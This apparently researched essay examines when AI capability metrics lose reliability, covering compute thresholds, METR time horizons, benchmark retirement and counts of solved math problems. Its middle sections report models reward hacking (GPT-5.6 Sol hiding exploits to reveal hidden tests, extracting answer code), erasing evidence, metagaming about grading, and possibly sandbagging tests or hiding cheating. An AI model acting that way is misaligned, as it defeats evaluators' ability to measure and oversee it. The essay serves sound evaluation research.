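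Correlations measured on small samples are less reliable. With only ten frontier models and a true correlation of 0.53, the 95% interval for the measured correlation runs from about −0.15 to 0.87, so it could look like no relationship or a very strong one.

A change in the fitted line or the scatter around it is a better warning sign, because selecting models by X changes neither. In the example, the scatter has a standard deviation of √0.19, or 0.44, before and after the selection. If it rose to 0.8 among new models, or if the line became much flatter, the relationship itself would have changed. This check assumes that a straight line fits the whole range, which is no longer true near a test's maximum score. Adding older, weaker models to the sample also restores the correlation, but it can hide a recent split, since almost any two measures of AI correlate across models released years apart.

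### Inputs that the metric leaves out

Researchers can compare models with the same value of a metric to look for inputs that the metric leaves out. For parameter count, those inputs turned out to be data and post-training.

For training compute, a new candidate signal is research done by AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI has sped up the company's progress. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research probably accounts for most of the extra speed. The faster AI systems find better training methods, the sooner a fixed legal threshold for compute goes out of date.

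Faster progress per unit of compute has other possible causes, including ordinary human research and tuning for benchmarks. The doubling also shows up in Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a fault in the index could affect the estimate. Outsiders can do little to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Successes that turn out to be shortcuts

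One signal is the share of passing runs that involved cheating, which reviewers can estimate by inspecting a sample. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR warned of the problem in June 2025 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. By early 2026, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's summary.

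That share is large enough to change a headline figure. If a model passes 60% of long tasks and 16% of those passes are cheats, it has passed about 50% without cheating, which is the success rate that defines the time horizon. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.4's horizon was about 5.7 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and longer when it counted cheating as success.

The scoring rule mattered most for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) found that the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

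| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Counting runs with cheating as failures probably understates what a model could do without cheating, while discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. A reasonable warning sign is a headline figure that moves outside its own interval when the treatment of cheating changes, as this one did.

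The measured cheating rate can rise even if models haven't become more inclined to cheat. METR thinks that prompts and the wording of tasks also affect the rate, and better monitors will catch more cases. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, adds that models may cheat more severely when stuck. If so, the same model would cheat more on a suite with harder tasks. To compare model generations, evaluators need to use the same tasks, prompts and monitors each time.

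### Models that recognize a test

Cheating raises a score, but a model that recognizes a test can also lower its score on purpose. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may hold back on evaluations, and describes work on automated monitors for deliberate underperformance. Suppose a model can solve 80% of a set of dangerous tasks, recognizes 60% of those solvable tasks as tests, and deliberately fails half of the ones it recognizes. It will score 56%. Running more tasks would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 80%, because the error isn't random.

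METR saw substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about how the evaluation worked. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) covers incidents from METR's own tests, companies' private reports and system cards, which are the safety documents that developers publish with their models. Its examples of deception include erasing evidence and "unwanted metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work.

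An improvement in the shortcut signal is hard to interpret, because a fall in detected cheating could mean that a model is honest or that it hides its cheating. METR took some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. OpenAI had also avoided training on the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure to conceal intentions. If a later model showed much less bad behavior, METR says it could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to evade detection. METR doesn't think tests before release can determine whether a model is honest or evading detection, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

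Evaluators can compare how well a model does on tasks that are obviously tests and on tasks taken from real use. If it does equally well on both, its awareness of being tested probably isn't affecting the score much. They can also compare attempts in which the model mentions being tested with attempts in which it doesn't, though a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

### How the signals would have done in the past

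The table applies these checks to earlier metrics. The delay is the time from the first clear signal to a change in how people used the metric.

| Metric | First clear signal | What happened next | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Omitted inputs (data and post-training), March 2022 | OpenAI withheld the number for GPT-4, March 2023 | 12 months |
| Perplexity | Disagreement with few-shot scores, 2022 | Pretraining researchers still use it, others moved to benchmarks | No clear date |
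| MMLU | Bunched top scores, 2024 | Companies stopped reporting it, 2025–26 | 1 to 2 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | Slower gains at the top, second half of 2025 | OpenAI dropped it, February 2026 | About 6 months |
| Training compute | Omitted inputs (GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with less compute), August 2025 | Laws still use it | Over 15 months so far |
| METR's earlier task suite | Cheating, June 2025; very wide interval, February 2026 | Longer tasks, November 2026 | 17 and 9 months |
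| ImageNet | Lower scores on fresh photographs, 2019 | Models kept their ranking | False alarm |
| ARC-AGI, first version | Bunched low scores | Reasoning models spread the scores out | False alarm |

Omitted inputs look like the most useful signal here, and they raised no false alarm in these cases. They also require the most judgment, since every metric omits many inputs and most never matter. Fresh questions and bunched scores each raised a false alarm. The shortcut signal gave METR the longest warning, but it warned of cheating in general, and the time horizon remained usable for many months afterward.

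Some problems gave no clear signal. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months without bunching at the top, and only an audit showed how many tasks were broken. The saturation index for FrontierMath Tier 4 was only moderate when Epoch declared the test saturated.

Choosing signals after the fact makes them look more reliable than they are. Most of the metrics in the table are ones we already know had problems, and with hindsight it's easy to find some number that moved first. A fair test would also count how often the same numbers moved on metrics that stayed sound. If each of six signals had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the signals were independent, a sound metric would set off at least one of them 47% of the time. Requiring two alarms would cut this to 11%, but it would also delay some true warnings. These signals won't deserve much trust until someone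 has fixed the thresholds in advance and applied them to a list of current metrics for a few years.

### Counting famous problems

These signals can be tested on the number of famous open problems that AI has solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record was four in a year, so the annual rate was 16 times the record. Quibbles about the list could not plausibly explain a jump that large. The count is strong evidence that AI has become much better at mathematics, but it will be a poor guide to how fast AI improves from here.

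The most obvious weakness of counting newly solved problems is that the supply is finite. Suppose that every six months AI solves 32% of the problems remaining on a list of 100. The successive counts will be 32, 22, 15 and 10, which looks like a sharp slowdown even though the success rate hasn't changed. If AI solves the easier problems first, the count could fall even while AI is getting better.

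New problems won't easily fill the gap. Left to Solve, a website where people can set AI agents to work on mathematics, lists 57,410 open problems, but the mathematician Terence Tao argues that good ones are scarce. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can ask for an absurdly distant digit of pi and learn nothing from the answer. Willison (2026) quotes Tao as saying that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. This gives researchers a reason to keep promising problems to themselves, which could reduce the supply of public ones.

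djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, which isn't a measure of difficulty. Papers mention a problem often when many results depend on it or when it's easy to state, and a problem can be both of those without being especially hard to prove. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead has language models compare pairs of problems for importance. That isn't difficulty either, and ProofAtlas warns that nearby ranks can be uncertain. Related problems can also inflate a count. One of OpenAI's October proofs, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, settled the separate question of Siegel zeros along the way.

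The count also leaves out how many problems AI attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release contained results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given its model. That is a rate of 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the Erdős problems on a budget of $300 per problem. These rates differ mainly because the problems and budgets differ, so they can't show a trend. But a company that tries ten times as many problems of the same kind with the same model will solve about ten times as many, which will look like progress if only the count is reported.

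The count also depends on what qualifies as a solution. Of the 372 problems, 63% had full solutions and another 27% had solutions to special cases. Counting only full solutions gives about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted. Withdrawals affect the count far less, since OpenAI had withdrawn only three proofs when Leech and colleagues wrote. It is harder to decide when AI should get credit. Epoch AI's *Open problems* counts a solution to a problem on its list only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. Epoch refused to count one solution because its human authors couldn't separate their reasoning from the AI's. According to djbinder, the Riemann hypothesis was solved by Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge working with internal Claude models, so whether it counts as solved by AI depends on the rule used.

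One warning sign would be a high share of counterexamples among AI results, because a computer can sometimes find counterexamples by search. Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples. djbinder found a similar share among AI results on the top 300 problems, slightly lower than the share among human results of the past decade.

A success rate would be more informative than a count. Every six months, researchers could draw problems at random from a large list, give each model the same budget, and judge the answers with a proof checker. Left to Solve has exact computer-readable statements for 1,939 problems, which is enough for many rounds. Random problems would often be the unrewarding kind that Tao describes, so the results would also need a measure of significance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes one such measure, which sorts problems into tiers based on mathematicians' opinions.

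### Retiring or refreshing a metric

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) proposes seven reasons to retire a benchmark. Four concern its scores and data: saturation, contamination, badly balanced answers and too many labeling errors. The others are tasks that no longer matter, assumptions that no longer hold, and words or labels whose meaning has changed. Some faults justify retiring only part of a benchmark. An earlier study of MMLU found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analyzed, but in only 6.49% of MMLU questions overall, so the designers could drop or repair the virology questions and keep most of the rest.

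San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds, preferring to let precedents build up as in case law. That flexibility helps with unforeseen faults, but it also lets anyone with a stake in a benchmark argue for keeping it another year. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers write the rules for revision and retirement when they create the benchmark. For instance, a designer could promise to stop publishing a headline score once the top five models have been statistically tied for six months, or once an audit finds errors in more than 5% of the questions.

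Refreshing a metric creates a break in the series, and the only way to measure the break is to run the same models on both versions. METR did this in January 2026 and found that the horizon of models since 2024 had doubled every 109 days on the old tasks and every 89 days on the new ones. Over a year, those rates amount to 10-fold and 17-fold growth. Without the overlap, readers would have mistaken the change of tasks for an acceleration. Both the overlap and harder tasks cost money. Lee calculates that METR would pay at least $8,000 for one person to attempt one 160-hour task.

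AI companies have the money to retire a benchmark but, as San Joaquin and colleagues point out, little incentive to do so when their models look good on it. OpenAI did, however, drop SWE-bench Verified. The people who designed a benchmark know it best, but they may want to protect their work or may have abandoned it. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore want outside bodies to be able to retire benchmarks too. Under their plan, the EU's AI Office would publish lists of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, with reasons, replacements and a right of appeal. Companies selling models in the EU would have to update their documentation by a deadline.

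The EU and Californian compute thresholds already have revision procedures, but no one has the authority to retire the count of famous problems solved by AI. Companies that announce solutions would have to publish how many problems they attempted and at what cost, and journalists would have to ask for those figures before printing the count.
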